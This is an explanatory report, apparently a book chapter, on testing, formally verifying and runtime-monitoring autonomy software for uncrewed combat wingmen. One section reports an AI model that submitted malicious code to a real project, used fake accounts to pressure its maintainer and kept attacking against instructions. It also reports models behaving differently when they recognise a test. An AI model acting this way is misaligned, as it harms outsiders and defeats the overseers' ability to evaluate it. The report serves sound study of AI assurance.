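The calculation is also valid only if the trials resemble the conditions of use. Engineers call a mismatch between the two "distribution shift". Suppose a perception network labels 99 per cent of aircraft correctly in clear conditions and 70 per cent under heavy jamming. If jamming affects 5 per cent of the test cases, the network labels 97.6 per cent correctly overall. If jamming affects 60 per cent of the cases in a war, the same network labels only 81.6 per cent correctly.

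A small but real civilian example comes from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a report on an annual contest between programs that check neural networks. The contest's material includes networks that learned to recognise German road signs. One of them correctly identified 96.5 per cent of German signs, 88.2 per cent of Belgian signs and 81.5 per cent of Chinese signs, even though its developers had removed every type of sign that Germany doesn't use.

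A tester who has separate scores for clear and jammed conditions can recalculate the average for a different mixture of the two, but this doesn't help when the meaning of the input changes. If an enemy fits its decoys with transmitters that imitate a fighter's radar, a signal that used to mean "fighter" may now mean "decoy", and the old scores don't measure how well the network handles these decoys. An air force can't easily collect examples in advance because the enemy has reason to hide the equipment until it is needed. The enemy can also look for the conditions in which the network performs worst (see "Deception and tampering by an adversary").

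Engineers usually address this by varying the simulator's settings widely during training, exposing the network to many kinds of weather, sensor noise and enemy behaviour. This helps with conditions they thought to vary. They can also add a detector that flags unfamiliar inputs, but then somebody has to decide what the wingman does when the detector flags one during a fight.

### Software that changes faster than its tests

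Each hour of testing covers only one version of the software. The invented fleet flies 30,000 hours a year, or 2,500 a month. If the vendor retrains its network monthly, each version flies at most 2,500 hours before it is replaced. By the 3/n rule, 2,500 hours without a loss support a claim of at most one loss in about 830 hours, which is 120 times weaker than the target.

Testers can pool test hours from several software versions only if they assume that each version is no worse than the last. That assumption is reasonable after a spelling correction on a display, but it is a guess after the software has been retrained.

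Releasing updates less often would give testers more time, but it would also leave known faults in the aircraft for longer and give the enemy longer to exploit them. Simulation can keep up with monthly releases because a vendor can run thousands of engagements overnight, but flight testing can't. With a short release cycle, more of the evidence therefore comes from the simulator, and tests run in the simulator can't reveal its own faults.

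### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification uses a mathematical proof instead of testing a sample of inputs. Engineers give a solver the network, a range for each input (the input region) and a statement about the output (the property). The solver either finds an input in the region that breaks the property (a counterexample) or proves that none exists.

A network with two hidden units is enough to show the method. Say a wingman should stay 2,000 feet from its leader, and the network decides how hard to correct its speed. The input x is the gap in thousands of feet, and the output y is the size of the correction in knots:

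h₁ = max(0, x − 2)

h₂ = max(0, 2 − x)

y = 20h₁ + 10h₂

The input region is every gap from 1,000 to 4,000 feet, and the property is that the correction never exceeds 45 knots. Over the whole region, h₁ can reach 2 and h₂ can reach 1, so y can be no more than 50. That limit is above 45, so the solver has not yet proved the property. The estimate is too high because it assumes both units can peak at the same gap, which is impossible.

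The solver therefore splits the region at x = 2. Below that point, h₁ is zero and y is at most 10. Above it, h₂ is zero and y is at most 40. Both maximums are under the 45-knot limit, so the property holds for every gap in the region, including those no tester would have tried. If the limit had been 35 knots, the solver would have returned a gap of 4,000 feet as a counterexample, because the correction there is 40 knots.

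Each unit in this network is either on or off, and the solver had to consider both cases. 300 such units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that even simple checks of this kind are NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast for every network. They looked for one that was fast enough for networks people wanted to use.

The test case was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. An early prototype used 45 small neural networks, each with 300 hidden units. Each network takes in the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading and both aircraft's speeds, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. The designers had trained the networks to imitate a much larger table of advice, so they had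 something close to a correct answer for each situation, which the designers of a tactics network don't have.

Reluplex builds on the simplex method, a standard way to solve sets of linear inequalities. It represents each hidden unit as two variables, the unit's input and output, and temporarily allows them to be inconsistent. It then fixes the inconsistencies one at a time, splitting a unit into its on and off cases only when necessary. Katz and colleagues found that the solver could ignore many of the units. They proved, for instance, that certain networks always advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never do so when it is close and on a collision course. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the approach to convolutional networks, which are commonly used to process images.

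Solvers have improved a great deal since then. The standard set of 186 ACAS Xu checks originally took anything from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the July 2026 competition, three programs completed all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds each. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47, so these prototype networks break about a quarter of the properties. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted eight teams; a year later there were eleven. The 2026 winner, a program called α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the main contest. Some of its results were:

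| Network | Trained numbers | Checks | Checks settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 each | 186 | 186 |
| Controller that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera | 203,000 | 60 | 60 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 |
| Image classifiers with 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because the designers of some sets removed the easy checks. Still, network size is clearly not the only thing that affects difficulty. Some of the checks on the largest network change only a single pixel, so the solver has little to compute. A small network is harder to verify if the input region is wide or its arithmetic is awkward, as in transformers.

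The approach network has 72,196 trained numbers, well within the size these programs handle. Engineers could plausibly prove that it never commands a turn towards a friendly aircraft close on that side, but that proof would cover only one decision. To show that the wingman stays 1,000 feet away for the next minute, they also need equations for how the aircraft responds, and they must track every possible position from one decision to the next. Some programs in the contest can do this, but the range of positions tends to widen at each step until the proof fails.

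Perception is harder still to verify because nobody can define "every image of an enemy fighter" as a range of pixel values. Researchers settle for proving that small changes to a known image don't change its label, and even that is hard. Ladner and colleagues describe an image classifier trained to make such proofs possible. It labelled 83.5 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, and the solver could prove that the labels of 66 per cent of them would withstand changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel. Proofs about known images give no assurance about an aircraft that looks unlike any in those images.

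The solvers themselves make mistakes. The organisers penalised NeuralSAT for 94 answers in the main contest, and the winner for one. ACT reported that it had proved all 200 checks on the vision transformers, while the winner proved 123. ACT's result may be a real advance, but a false proof could easily go unnoticed because the winner's developers, who designed this set of checks, had removed most of the cases with known counterexamples. The organisers also penalised ten of ACT's answers elsewhere. Many solvers also assume exact arithmetic, but aircraft computers round numbers, so a property that only just holds in the proof may fail in flight.

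Formal methods may eventually help with monthly updates. The competition's new format for writing properties can describe two networks at once, so engineers could use a solver to prove that a retrained network never differs from the old one by more than a stated amount. A new set of 50 ACAS Xu checks appears to make this kind of comparison, although its designers had not yet published a description. The winner settled all 50. The method would be more useful for small corrections than for updates meant to change the tactics.

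### Searching for rare failures

When a proof isn't feasible, testers can use the simulator to search for failures instead of relying on random runs to produce them. A failure that happens once in a million encounters usually takes about a million random runs to appear. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) gives this as the reason random simulation can fall short for systems with many inputs and few failures.

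One alternative is importance sampling, in which testers make dangerous conditions more common in the test runs and then correct the results for the change. Suppose a wingman sometimes fails when the target turns hard just as flight autonomy hands over to mission autonomy, a coincidence that occurs in one encounter in 10,000. A thousand random runs would probably not include it, so the testers force it to happen in 500 of 1,000 runs, which makes it 5,000 times too frequent. Each failure in those runs therefore counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. If 300 of the 500 runs fail, the estimated failure rate is 300 ÷ 5,000 ÷ 1,000, or 6 in 100,000 encounters.

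Importance sampling works best when testers already suspect which conditions are dangerous, whereas adaptive stress testing searches for those conditions. A second learning program controls the disturbances in the simulator, such as sensor errors and the other aircraft's manoeuvres, and is rewarded for finding the most likely sequence of events that causes a failure. The reward includes the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities at each step. A failure that needs a single event with a probability of 0.01 therefore scores higher than one that needs three independent events with a probability of 0.1 each, because their combined probability is only 0.001.

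*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes how a team used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing them. The team searched for near collisions among two and three aircraft and gave the results to the developers. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines a near collision for this kind of work as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The team also stress-tested ACAS X against the older system it was to replace. The same comparison would be a sensible check on a monthly update to a wingman, since a commander mainly wants to know what the new version gets wrong that the old one got right.

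A failure found in this way is useful because an engineer can replay it and fix the cause, although the cause is sometimes a fault in the simulator. A search that finds no failures is weaker evidence. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of the field, notes that stress tests and estimates of failure probability may not cover every scenario, so neither guarantees performance.

Finding the most likely failure requires a model of how likely each event is, which is harder to build for air combat. Engineers in civil aviation can build one from radar recordings of ordinary traffic, but there are no such recordings of a future war. An enemy who learns that a certain turn confuses the wingman will also keep making that turn. For tactics, the search is therefore better at finding weaknesses than at estimating a failure rate.

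### What cheaper proofs leave undone

AI systems can now write long mathematical proofs in a formal language, and a small conventional program can check every step. People no longer have to trust the system that wrote the proof, only the checker and the statement that was proved. Software for verifying networks is also getting easier to produce. Vibecheck, which its developers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Anthropic's AI coding tool, Claude Code, came second in the 2026 competition. It scored 2,278.6 points in the main contest against the winner's 2,344, and the organisers penalised none of its answers.

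Vibecheck's answers don't yet come with proofs that another program can check. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal for the contest is to require such a proof whenever a solver claims that no counterexample exists. This would deal with most of the worry about faulty solvers and make retesting much easier, since a vendor could rerun hundreds of proofs on every new version of a network.

People who understand the task still have to choose which property to check. The 2026 contest included 50 new checks of whether ACAS Xu networks are monotonic, meaning that as a given input rises, the output either never falls or never rises. Four programs found counterexamples to all 50. A solver can't determine whether this means the networks are faulty or that a good collision-avoidance system shouldn't be monotonic in this way.

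The same uncertainty would arise with a wingman. A pilot who is already very close to an enemy may do better to turn towards him and get past his nose. But an engineer might well write down the property "the closer the threat, the harder the wingman turns away", because it sounds like common sense. A network that satisfied it would then be provably worse at fighting. As proofs get easier to produce, engineers will be able to check many more properties, and the main limit will be finding pilots with the time to say which ones are right.

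This looks like real progress on the safety claim, because engineers will increasingly be able to prove that the software stays within the limits they set. It helps much less with the quality claim, because there is no formula for a good tactical decision that the solver could check.

### Language models that recognise a test

A decision aid that uses a large language model is also hard to verify because it may behave differently when its situation looks like a test. This could happen because the model receives descriptions of its situation in words, and its training text may include a good deal about how people test AI.

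The best public evidence comes from cybersecurity. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026), published in October, describes a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 model in July. The model submitted malicious code to a real, unrelated software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. No harm resulted. The technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), found that the model had often stated, on poor grounds, that the maintainer was simulated. Air forces routinely mix real and simulated aircraft in their exercises, so a decision aid could similarly treat a real airliner as simulated, which is the opposite of the mistake testers usually worry about.

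Järviniemi and colleagues then put eight models through 100 simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, the later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent and Opus 5.5 in none. But the later Anthropic models were much more likely to write in their reasoning that the exercise might be a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs, though it identified such a test 45 per cent of the time when the researchers asked what the exercise was for. The researchers can't say whether the newer models behave better or merely recognise the test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was harder still to interpret, because in 89 per cent of runs its reasoning correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated.

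AI models appear to be recognising tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a forum post on Anthropic's published assessment of Mythos 5.2, reports that awareness of being tested influenced a concrete choice in 43 per cent of the audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. These figures are rough because they rely on another AI model's judgement. The post mainly criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

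Testers need to watch the model act, because asking it what it would do is not enough. The institute's researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to Mythos 5's notes, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. The more they added, the more often the model said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. Yet it continued the attack in every run they sampled, even with all 16. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A battle-management aid could similarly answer every test question about the rules of engagement correctly and then recommend a strike that breaks them.

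No air force has published a comparable experiment on a battle-management aid, and behaviour in hacking exercises may not carry over to one. If it does, extra trials won't help much, because the 3/n rule applies only to conditions like those of the trials, and a model that can recognise a trial may behave differently in a war. An air force could partly address this by running the aid silently beside human staff during routine air patrols, where all the data are real, but these patrols include very few of the decisions that a large battle would require.

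## Software that limits what a learned pilot can do

Engineers who can't verify a learned pilot can still restrict what it does with the aircraft. They use runtime assurance, in which a trusted monitor can override a complex controller in flight. American fighters have carried a similar monitor since 2014, although it checks a human pilot rather than a learned one.

### A pull-up at the last moment

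A pilot who blacks out in a hard turn, loses track of which way is up or concentrates too long on a target can fly an undamaged jet into the ground. Lockheed Martin, NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to prevent such crashes. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to them.

Auto GCAS uses GPS to locate the aircraft and compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. If it calculates that the jet is about to hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it. Fighter pilots often fly low and dive steeply on purpose, so Auto GCAS waits until the last moment to avoid interrupting these manoeuvres. A student training with the Arizona Air National Guard passed out at high speed. Auto GCAS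 began the recovery, and the student regained consciousness in time to pull harder.

Lockheed Martin credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014, or about one aircraft a year. The head of its Israeli business gave the same figures as a minimum when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2 December 2026). The US Navy is also about to install it on two types of carrier jet, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS...*. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, which gives an older total of 11 aircraft saved, estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths in such collisions.

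The flight tests are better evidence of the failure rate than the count of saves, which leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent and pull-ups that nobody needed. According to Air Combat Command, testers had recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups in 103 flights without a failure by autumn 2010. By the 3/n rule, that supports a failure rate of no more than about one in 560 pull-ups.

This would be a very poor figure for an autopilot, but a monitor has to work only when something else has already gone wrong. Suppose that without the monitor, pilots would hit the ground once in 100,000 flying hours (an invented rate), and that real emergencies resemble the tests. If the monitor fails in one emergency out of 560, the combined rate is one crash in 56 million hours, which no air force could demonstrate by flying.

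### Checking for a way out

The same arrangement works if a neural network replaces the pilot. Many times a second, the aircraft's computers go through these steps:

1. The network proposes a command, such as a roll rate.
2. The monitor predicts where the aircraft would go if it started a backup manoeuvre now.
3. If that manoeuvre would keep the aircraft inside every limit with room to spare, the network's command goes through.
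4. If the room is running out, the backup manoeuvre takes over, wholly or partly, until the danger has passed.

The monitor has to predict where the aircraft is going, because an aircraft can be within its limits and already certain to break them. Suppose a wingman must stay at least 1,000 feet from its leader. It is 2,000 feet behind, closing at 200 feet per second, and its only backup maneuver is to slow down by 10 feet per second every second. It needs 200² ÷ (2 × 10) = 2,000 feet to match the leader's speed, but it has only 1,000 feet to spare. A monitor that checked only the current distance would not intervene for another five seconds. To preserve the required separation, the monitor had to intervene before the gap fell below 3,000 feet.

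The safety case then depends on the monitor, the backup manoeuvre and the mechanism that switches between controllers. All three can be ordinary handwritten code, which suits the methods in DO-178C.

Auto GCAS takes full control when it acts. This is fine for a rare emergency, but on a wingman that spends a whole fight near the edge of its permitted airspace, control could switch back and forth constantly. Engineers have therefore developed filters that change the proposed command only as much as safety requires.

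Many filters use a control barrier function, a formula that limits how fast an aircraft may use up its safety margin. If h is the margin, in feet above a minimum altitude, the rule can be as simple as

dh/dt ≥ −αh

With α at 0.1 per second, an aircraft 2,000 feet above the floor may descend at up to 200 feet per second. The limit falls to 50 feet per second at 500 feet above the floor, and to zero at the floor. The filter then picks the command that is closest to the network's among those that obey the rule.

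*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (Molnar, Kannan and colleagues, 2024) used this method to keep a simulated aircraft clear of both another aircraft and geofences (invisible boundaries around permitted airspace) at the same time. An aircraft has to roll before it can turn, so the margin responds to the controls only after a delay. The formula took some care to build because it had to account for that delay.

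Molnar and colleagues assume that the aircraft can carry out any command the rule produces, but a real jet can roll and pull only so hard. They acknowledge that the formal guarantee no longer holds if engineers cap the commands, or relax the rule when it requires more than the jet can do. In their simulations, they tuned the controllers to keep the commands reasonable.

### A safety margin that includes the escape

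A filter called Guardrails accounts for control limits by basing its safety margin on a manoeuvre the aircraft can fly. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes the mathematics and the flight tests on the X-62A.

The safety function h is zero or more when the aircraft is within its limits. For an altitude floor, h is the height above the floor, and for a ceiling, it is the height below it. For a geofence, the designers converted the distance to the fence into a time to reach it. When several limits apply, h is the smallest of their margins.

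The backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn, to whichever side makes the turn shorter. In a steady level turn at bank angle φ and speed V, the load factor (the number of g) is 1/cos φ and the radius is

R = V²/(g tan φ)

At 400 knots and 60 degrees of bank, the aircraft pulls 2 g and its turn radius is about 8,200 feet. If it is flying straight at a fence 5,000 feet ahead, h is still positive, but the aircraft will cross the fence even if it starts this turn immediately. A 75-degree bank would cut the radius to about 3,800 feet but require 3.9 g.

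Guardrails therefore calculates a stricter margin, h_I. It simulates the backup turn from the aircraft's present state x for a fixed time T. If x_θ is the predicted state θ seconds into the turn, then

h_I(x) = min{ h_b(x_T), min over 0 ≤ θ ≤ T of h(x_θ) }

The inner minimum is the smallest margin at any point in the turn. The function h_b is zero or more if the aircraft has completed the turn by time T. So if h_I is zero or more, the aircraft could start the turn now and finish it by time T without crossing a limit.

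All the states that pass this test form the implicit safe set. It is "implicit" because nobody writes down its boundary in advance, which would be very hard for an aircraft model with eight state variables. The computer only has to check whether the current state is in the set.

Guardrails then blends the pilot's command k_d with the backup command k_b:

k = (1 − λ)k_d + λk_b

λ = exp(−β max{0, h_I})

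λ is the share of control that goes to the backup. It is close to 0 when h_I is large and exactly 1 when h_I is zero. The constant β sets how quickly it rises in between.

For an example with invented figures, suppose a jet is diving at 19,900 feet above a floor of 18,700 feet, so h is 1,200 feet. The simulated turn loses another 700 feet before the jet levels out, so h_I is 500 feet. With β at 0.002 per foot, λ = exp(−1), or about 0.37. The pilot is pushing the nose down, which asks for 0.5 g and no roll. The backup asks for 2 g and a roll of 30 degrees per second. The blended load factor is

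0.63 × 0.5 + 0.37 × 2 ≈ 1.05 g

and the blended roll rate is 0.37 × 30, or about 11 degrees per second. If the two controllers kept asking for the same things at other margins, the result would be:

| h_I (feet) | λ | Load factor (g) | Roll rate (degrees per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.5 |
| 500 | 0.37 | 1.05 | 11 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 1.73 | 25 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 30 |

Guardrails would barely affect the pilot at a margin of 2,000 feet. At the edge of the safe set, only the backup turn controls the aircraft, and by construction that turn stays inside the limits, so the pilot can't push the aircraft out as long as the aircraft behaves like the model.

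The scale of each margin also affects the blend. h_I combines margins measured in feet, seconds and degrees of turn. Multiplying one of them by ten doesn't change where it reaches zero, but it changes how soon λ rises. Engineers have to choose those scales and test them as carefully as they test β.

### Five flights against the limits

Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails with the US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California between 9 and 20 September 2024. A human pilot flew 14 test points (short planned trials) in five flights and tried to break the limits. The team counts all 14 as successes.

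The permitted load factor was 0.2 to 4 g. The pilot pulled hard on the stick and commanded far more, but the command that Guardrails passed on stayed in range. The actual load on the aircraft overshot the limits by fractions of a g, because the team had capped the command instead of predicting the load, and the real controls respond in a more complicated way than the model assumed. A wider margin would probably fix this.

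The altitude band ran from 18,700 to 22,700 feet. The pilot started just under 21,000 feet and pushed against the ceiling and then the floor, but the aircraft crossed neither. λ stayed below 1 throughout, so the pilot always kept some control. When the pilot steered away from a limit, λ quickly fell and Guardrails stopped interfering.

In the geofence test, the aircraft flew straight at the fence until Guardrails banked it and turned it parallel. For about 25 seconds the pilot commanded a roll towards the forbidden side, but λ was close to 1 and the aircraft kept flying along the fence.

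The hardest trials combined all three kinds of limit. In one, Guardrails turned the jet away from the fence and gave back control when the pilot steered clear. It then stopped a second attempt to cross it while the jet was also descending to the floor. When the pilot then pulled up hard, Guardrails allowed the climb but limited the commanded load to 4 g. In another trial, attacks like these continued for ten minutes.

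The team believes these flights were the first use of control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. They are good evidence that the method works on a real fighter as well as in simulation, but much weaker evidence that it is reliable. Fourteen successes in 14 independent trials would still be compatible with a failure rate of 19 per cent. Several test points included repeated attempts, which helps, but all the tests shared one aircraft, one test range and two weeks of flying.

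### Wind, bouncing and other aircraft

The monitor's forecast depends on how accurately it models the aircraft. Singletary and colleagues modelled the X-62A as a single point that always faces its direction of travel, with simple delays in roll and load factor and no wind. At 400 knots and 60 degrees of bank, a quarter turn takes about 19 seconds. A 60-knot wind blowing towards the fence would carry the jet about 1,900 feet in that time. The monitor would detect the drift as it updated the aircraft's position, but an aircraft that had started at the edge of the safe set would have no room left to correct it. Designers can add a margin for wind, which makes the monitor intervene earlier.

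The team found that Guardrails intervened relatively far from the floor. When the pilot kept pushing down, the jet bounced gently. Each push reduced h_I and raised λ, so the backup command lifted the jet. The climb increased h_I and lowered λ, so the pilot's push took effect again.

The two faults need opposite fixes. In the worked example, halving β to 0.001 would raise λ from 0.37 to 0.61 at a margin of 500 feet. The backup would then dominate sooner and might damp the bouncing, but it would also take more control from the pilot well above the floor. The team left the bouncing in because they prioritized the pilot's authority near the limits. An air force might reasonably choose differently for an uncrewed wingman.

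The X-62A also lost speed rapidly in some tests, and the model had no equation for speed. The researchers suggest adding limits on pitch and on the angle at which the wings meet the air.

Guardrails had no function for avoiding other aircraft, which is a serious gap for a wingman. The researchers propose adding the distance between two aircraft to h, with an evasive manoeuvre as the backup. The main obstacle is probably the data link rather than the software. By 2017, AFRL had successfully flown a version of Auto GCAS that also avoids other aircraft, but it couldn't field the system on the F-16. Before further tests planned for 2022, AFRL said it still had no operational data link with the speed and encryption needed to share positions between jets. A wingman that relies on its leader's position reports needs much the same link.

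These flights did not test Guardrails with an AI pilot. The X-62A has flown dogfights under learned software (see "From simulator to flight test"), but in separate tests. In theory, the guarantee doesn't depend on what supplies k_d. It requires only that the command not jump as the aircraft's state changes, and networks built from units like max(0, Wx + b) meet that condition.

A network may respond differently from a test pilot when the monitor alters its commands. If its training didn't include the monitor, these changes will be new to it and could cause worse bouncing or poor flying. Developers can run the monitor during training, but the network may then learn to rely on it. For example, a score that rewards fast approaches could teach the network to dive at the floor and let the monitor level the aircraft out.

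### Who does what in a test flight

A monitor is only one of several protections in a flight test. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) sets out what each protection would have to do in a hypothetical test named Have Leash. A neural network would fly the X-62A or a specially equipped Learjet into formation with a piloted leader. A filter based on control barrier functions would prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside a geofence.

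The researchers used a method that looks at every signal passing between two parts of the system. For each one, they asked what would happen if it was wrong, missing, too early or too late, or lasted for the wrong length of time. They then wrote requirements to prevent the dangerous cases. The main duties fall as follows:

| Who or what | Duties |
|---|---|
| Collision and geofence monitor | Correct any network command that would break separation or leave the airspace; stay within structural limits and what the pilot's body can stand; act only when necessary; check its inputs; report its own faults |
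| Envelope protection | Hand control to the safety pilot if speed, load factor or a similar quantity passes a set limit |
| Safety pilot | Keep the leader in sight; stay out of its jet wash; take over if anything looks wrong |
| Leader's pilot | Fly a planned, predictable path |
| Ground station and range | Choose the test points; coordinate the airspace; stop the test if necessary |
| Test rules | Daylight and good weather; no close traffic; an altitude band that keeps the aircraft away from the ground; no enemy action |

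The monitor covers only a small share of the risks. It doesn't protect against hitting the ground, because the altitude band does that. It also has no model of jet wash, the turbulent air behind the leader that can make a following aircraft lose control. The researchers leave jet wash to the safety pilot and require the team to tell the pilot that the monitor won't help with it.

The US Air Force's VENOM programme, which has six modified F-16s at Eglin, relies on pilots in a similar way. The autonomy software runs on top of the jets' unchanged core avionics, and a person commands the take-off and can override the software at any time. Small Wars Journal's *The F-16 Flies With AI* (2026) links this arrangement to short certification times.

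An FQ-44 has no safety pilot, and in war it has no test range. Unless software or the F-22 pilot takes over the duties in the lower rows of the table, nobody will perform them, and that pilot is busy and may be many miles away. Success in a test like Have Leash would support a claim about the monitor combined with the protections in those rows, so it would be weaker evidence for an uncrewed aircraft than it might appear.

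The analysis also showed several ways a correct monitor can fail because of what it is connected to. If the monitor sends a speed of 500 feet per second and the aircraft reads the number as knots, the aircraft receives a command for 500 knots instead of about 296. If a leader flying at 400 knots sends its position half a second late, the wingman places it about 340 feet from its true position, which uses up a third of a 1,000-foot separation limit. Hobbs and colleagues therefore want all the parts to share a clock and use the same units.

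A wrong position is harder to detect because the network, the monitor and the envelope protection all receive the same reports (see "Flying and fighting without GPS or a reliable data link"). The safety pilot can check the position independently by looking out of the window.

The crew can cause some failures. An engineer might switch the monitor off and on again when the aircraft is already too close to its leader, or enter a new geofence that leaves no room to turn. The researchers want the controls to check for both errors and warn the crew.

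### Replacing the tactics without reopening the airframe

The division between flight autonomy and mission autonomy on CCAs also depends on runtime assurance. If the tactics software controlled the throttle and control surfaces directly, retraining it could require reassessing the aircraft against nearly every airworthiness criterion.

The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) puts a fixed interface between the mission software and the flight software. A consortium that includes the Air Force defined standard connections for it and wrote reference code and a development kit for vendors, according to Mobility Engineering's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*. The aircraft makers are responsible for integrating the two kinds of software.

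Suppose mission autonomy commands a heading of 090 at 450 knots and 20,000 feet. Flight autonomy checks the message's format and whether the aircraft can safely carry out the command, then executes, alters or rejects it. The airworthiness engineers can treat mission autonomy as untrusted and ask whether the aircraft stays safe whatever commands arrive. If they can show that it does, the result still holds when another vendor's software sends the commands.

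This reasoning underlies the claim, which ExecutiveGov repeated in July 2026, that the service can update mission software without affecting airworthiness. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* similarly describes AI pilots that vendors can update separately from safety-critical flight software. Shephard Media's *AI mission-autonomy software integration and partnerships see progress across CCA efforts* reports that European programmes have also taken steps towards adding mission autonomy to their uncrewed prototypes.

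The benefit applies only to the airworthiness row of the approvals table. Flight autonomy's checks on speed and height don't affect whom the wingman attacks, so they can't replace the other reviews.

### Where the separation leaks

Even for airworthiness, the argument holds only if flight autonomy can cope with every sequence of commands, including any that no earlier mission software produced. Suppose the monitor fails once in 10,000 interventions. The current mission software is cautious and triggers it once in 100 flying hours, so the monitor fails about once in a million hours. If a vendor then supplies better tactics that use the aircraft's full performance and trigger the monitor ten times an hour, the monitor will fail about once in 1,000 hours, even with its code unchanged.

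The airworthiness case therefore depends on how often the monitor has to intervene. A sensible rule would be to count its interventions in simulation for each new version of the mission software and reopen the approval if the rate exceeds an agreed limit. This would add little work, since vendors already run those simulations.

The monitor also can't reliably prevent hazards that it doesn't measure. A series of commands could satisfy every limit on height, speed and distance and still take the wingman through its leader's jet wash, or leave it without enough fuel to get home. The old mission software may have avoided both hazards even though no one had written a requirement for flight autonomy to prevent them. Engineers would then discover the gap only after replacing that software.

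Sharing a processor can also undermine the separation between the two kinds of software, because a mission program that takes too much computing time can delay the monitor's output. Hobbs and colleagues require the monitor to finish within a set part of each computing cycle, but this can be guaranteed only if the computer reserves that time. Separate processors would be safer but would add weight and cost.

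These leaks don't justify abandoning the architecture, because the alternative, in which every tactical update can affect the flight controls, is worse. But engineers have to demonstrate for each aircraft that the mission software can be updated "without affecting airworthiness," and keep checking as the software changes.

### No backup manoeuvre for a bad tactic

Runtime assurance needs a margin that a computer can measure and a backup action that is nearly always safe. In avoiding ground collisions, the margin is height and the backup is to pull up. Air combat tactics have neither. If a wingman fires its last missile at a decoy while well above the altitude floor, inside the geofence and a mile from the F-22, the monitor will not intervene, because everything it measures is within limits.

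Designers can write limits that enforce some tactical rules, such as blocking any missile release that the pilot hasn't authorised. That limit wouldn't stop a wasteful shot that the pilot approved because the screen showed a fighter. To block wasteful shots, the monitor would need a reliable formula for the value of a shot, and if engineers had one, they could have put it in the mission autonomy itself.

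It is also unclear what the backup would be. Turning for home protects the wingman but may leave the F-22 alone against four aircraft. Holding fire is usually the cautious choice, but not when an enemy is about to shoot at the pilot.

Safety limits can interfere with good tactics. The wingman's best escape from an enemy missile may be to dive through the altitude floor, but the monitor would pull it back up into danger. An F-16 pilot can override Auto GCAS, but an uncrewed wingman has nobody aboard to override its monitor, and the F-22 pilot may not have time. The air force could let mission autonomy relax the limit in an emergency, but the learned software would then control when the monitor applies, and the monitor would no longer protect the aircraft from that software's mistakes.

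## From simulator to flight test

Runtime assurance can keep a wingman from crashing into the ground, but developers still have to test how well it fights. They start in a simulator and end in exercises with ordinary squadron crews. Each stage replaces something simulated with something real, which can expose faults that earlier stages couldn't.

| Stage | American example | What it can newly expose |
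|---|---|---|
| Simulation | AlphaDogfight Trials, 2020 | Weak tactics, over a very large number of engagements |
| Aircraft hardware on the ground | Project VENOM's ground tests, up to 2026 | Slow data, wrong units, faults in wiring and computers |
| Test aircraft with a safety pilot | X-62A, from December 2022 | Differences between the real aircraft and its mathematical model |
| Uncrewed prototype | YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, from August 2025 | Faults in a new airframe and its autopilot, with nobody aboard to take over |
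| Exercise with operational crews | Creech and Emerald Flag, 2026 | Mistakes and delays when people who didn't build the aircraft load, launch and command it |

### Winning in a simulator

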